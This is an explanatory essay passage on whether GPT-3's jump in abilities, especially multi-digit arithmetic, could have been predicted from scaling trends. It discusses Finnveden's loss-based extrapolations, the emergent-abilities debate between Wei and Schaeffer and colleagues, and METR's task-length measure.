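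Memorization can't explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17 of the 2,000. When GPT-3 got an answer wrong, it had often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and under 10% on five-digit ones.

A participant in the 2021 debate pointed out that an ability can improve gradually over a range of model sizes and still appear suddenly if developers jump across the whole range at once. The GPT-3 version closest in size to GPT-2 got 4.5% on two-digit addition, and the full GPT-3 got 100%. The 13-billion-parameter model was about halfway between them, but OpenAI published its results at the same time as GPT-3's, so outsiders had no warning.

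Other abilities improved without such a jump. Brown and colleagues asked around 80 people per model to distinguish short news articles written by the model from real ones. Participants were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 62% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Writing convincing text is probably the ability that most impressed the public, and most of the improvement on this test came in models smaller than GPT-3.

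GPT-2 and GPT-3 can be compared directly on a few practical tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, GPT-2 scored 4%, while GPT-3 scored 14.6% zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 4.4% zero-shot, about the same as GPT-2, so the full model's gains probably came mostly from its larger size and the examples in the prompt. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 and GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot.

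### The average over 42 benchmarks

Brown and colleagues also averaged the scores on all 42 of their benchmarks that measure accuracy. The average rose steadily with model size in the zero-shot setting and faster in the few-shot setting, where the curve steepened towards the largest model. They warned that the chart gives only a rough impression and should not be treated as a rigorous benchmark.

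Much of that steepening comes from the choice of benchmarks. Lukas Finnveden noticed in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that ten of the 42 benchmarks test arithmetic, more than any other skill. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, their scores rose by 30 to 40 points on average, enough to raise the overall average by about eight points. When Finnveden weighted each category of task equally, the acceleration at the end became much weaker.

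Equal weights are also arbitrary, since they give 374 analogy questions from an old college entrance exam as much influence as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests. No neutral average exists, so whether GPT-3's practical abilities jumped depends partly on how much weight arithmetic gets.

### Predicting task scores from loss

Finnveden's post is the most direct attempt to test whether loss predicts task performance. He plotted each GPT-3 model's few-shot scores against its loss on ordinary text instead of its size. He then rescaled each score from 0 for guessing to 1 for his estimate of the best possible result, averaged the scores within 11 categories, and fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves. He used the scaling laws of January 2020 to work out how much compute a future model would need to reach each loss.

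The method assumes that two models with the same loss are about equally good at other tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on less. It doesn't assume that all tasks improve at the same rate.

Finnveden found that most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates and that GPT-3 was in line with the smaller models. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people had written to fool language models. On ANLI, even GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. He suspected that scores on arithmetic and unscrambling rose so quickly because these are narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. He added that if the abilities that matter most in future are equally narrow, further scaling could bring surprises.

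He also said GPT-3 was arguably a case where a sudden increase in spending caused a sudden increase in performance. This is compatible with his main finding, because his charts plot progress against loss and compute, not time.

Finnveden had seen GPT-3's scores when he chose the method, so its good fit to GPT-3 is weak evidence. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM provided a better test in 2022. Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compared its scores with curves fitted only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM's average score was right on trend. The model did better than expected on SuperGLUE and worse on general knowledge questions, pronoun puzzles and tasks such as completing a passage.

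He was cautious about this success. Google could draw on two years of better methods, so a model exactly on trend could be seen as slightly disappointing. Google also hadn't reported PaLM's loss on the same text, so he had to estimate it from the model's size and training data, using a scaling law that research had just revised.

In May 2023, Finnveden added GPT-4, though he had scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the curve on school science questions, below it on two other benchmarks and on it for the fourth, and its average was again on trend. So loss predicted the average fairly well for models much larger than GPT-3, but the predictions for individual categories were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This supports Christiano and Barnett on broad measures of performance, but it is little help in predicting the particular abilities Gwern was asking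 about.

### The claim that abilities emerge suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the best-known account of jumps like the one in arithmetic. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a typical chart, accuracy stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

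Several of their examples come from GPT-3. Three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion. GPT-3 was also the first model in its family to do clearly better than guessing on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects such as history, mathematics and law.

These thresholds depend on the model as well as the task. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 could begin to do with 13 billion. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better.

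Extrapolating from failure was also unreliable. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues thought this might be because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and proposed trying a large model that reads in both directions. But the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later did well on the test.

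Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against WikiText-103 perplexity for two model families, Gopher and Chinchilla. The curve looked much like the one for compute, with accuracy flat at high perplexities and rising at low ones. Perplexity and ability were therefore related, but no one could have predicted from the flat part of the curve where accuracy would start to rise.

### All-or-nothing scoring

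In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score answers creates most of these jumps. An addition test usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting an answer of $L$ digits entirely right is

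$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

Suppose that each tenfold increase in size halves a model's loss per digit, and that the answers have five digits.

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Wrong digits out of five | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
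| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

Per-digit accuracy improves most at the first step, from 20% to 45%, but whole-answer accuracy hardly moves. Whole-answer accuracy then climbs from 2% to 37% over the next two steps, even as per-digit gains shrink. In a test of 200 problems, the smallest model would probably get none right and appear to lack the ability completely.

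Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored each answer by the number of changes needed to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even the small models did better than chance on ordinary accuracy when they were tested on many more problems. The researchers also found that over 92% of the cases of emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores.

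One of these is the standard score for multiple-choice questions, under which a model can become much more confident in the right option and get no credit until that option becomes its first choice. LaMDA's jumps on such questions disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities the model gives to the options.

GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check of how much this explains. If the answer to a three-digit addition has four digits, the formula implies that the accuracy per digit is the fourth root of the score. That gives 20% for the smallest model, 31% at 6.7 billion parameters, 54% at 13 billion and 95% at 175 billion. This rise is far more gradual than the rise in the scores themselves, from 0.15% to 80.4%. But it still steepens, with accuracy per digit increasing 11 points over the 54-fold increase in size to 6.7 billion parameters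 and 23 points over the next doubling.

These figures are approximate, because one missed carry can spoil several digits and GPT-3 doesn't always process numbers one digit at a time. Still, they suggest that scoring accounts for much of the jump in arithmetic, but perhaps not all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues' test couldn't settle this, because the 13-billion-parameter model, where the bend appears, wasn't among the four sizes OpenAI offered at the time.

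### Objections to the scoring explanation

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* collected responses from other researchers. Jason Wei maintained that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. This is a strong point about usefulness, since one wrong digit can put a sum off by thousands. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic thought some jumps persist even with continuous scores.

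*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports Tamkin on this. It tracks models' performance on MMLU and a similar collection of Chinese exams during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The last two are smooth measures, so they should have improved from the start if smooth scoring always removed the jump.

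That result partly supports both sides of the 2021 dispute. Loss was a good indicator of when the models would start to do well on these exams, as Barnett would expect. But the researchers found the threshold by testing models on both sides of it, so a forecaster with only the weaker models would not have known where it was.

Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests that someone who had tracked partial credit on addition in 2019 might have noticed small models improving and expected models to succeed eventually. But this only works for abilities that someone has thought to test, and few people were testing language models on addition before GPT-3.

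Researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as appearing abruptly and being hard to predict from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes whether they are sudden as contested.

### A later measure that reaches back to GPT-2

In 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure that is closer to practical ability than perplexity is. METR timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the length of task that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about two seconds for GPT-2 and nine seconds for GPT-3. For the best models from 2019 to early 2025, METR found that this length doubled about every seven months.

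Going from two to nine seconds in fifteen months is also a doubling about every seven months, so GPT-3 is on the trend. These two estimates are much less certain than the later ones because neither model could do the longer tasks, so the estimates depend on very short tasks that take people a few seconds each. The figures are also rounded, and if GPT-2's true figure were 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, the doubling time would be about six or eight months. METR used both points to fit the trend, so their agreement with it isn't an independent test.

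The measure offers no sign that GPT-3 was a large jump in practical ability, but it could easily miss a lead of several months.

### What forecasters had predicted

In the 2021 debate, Gwern asked Barnett to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 what a model of GPT-2's size would do, or that further scaling would produce few-shot learning. Barnett knew of nobody, but he considered this a much more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured performance. He argued that the lack of forecasts would count against people who believed in trends only if they had predicted something else.

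Another participant thought the lack of forecasts suggested that extending trends couldn't predict a model's abilities from its scale. Such predictions would be extremely valuable, they argued, so somebody would probably have tried if the method worked. They acknowledged that OpenAI had in effect made a broad prediction by spending so much on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues describe the model as a test of whether few-shot learning would improve with scale as strongly as loss had, but they don't report predicting scores for particular tasks.

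Many people also misjudged GPT-3 after its scores were public. Barnett first suggested that OpenAI was good at marketing its results, but he withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern pointed out that the company had done little more than post a paper. Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the consensus at the time was disappointment, because a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed over the following months, as people saw what the model wrote.

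Gwern's own forecasts in that essay show how hard it is to do better. He expected models of PaLM's size to gain new abilities once developers trained them on enough text, but wrote that those abilities might go undiscovered because so few people would get to experiment with the models. His forecasts about media were more successful. He expected AI to learn to generate video next, though he warned that scaling it up could take a long time, and he expected somebody to work on music eventually. He later said his most important mistake was expecting the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page, and its popularity surprised even the company.
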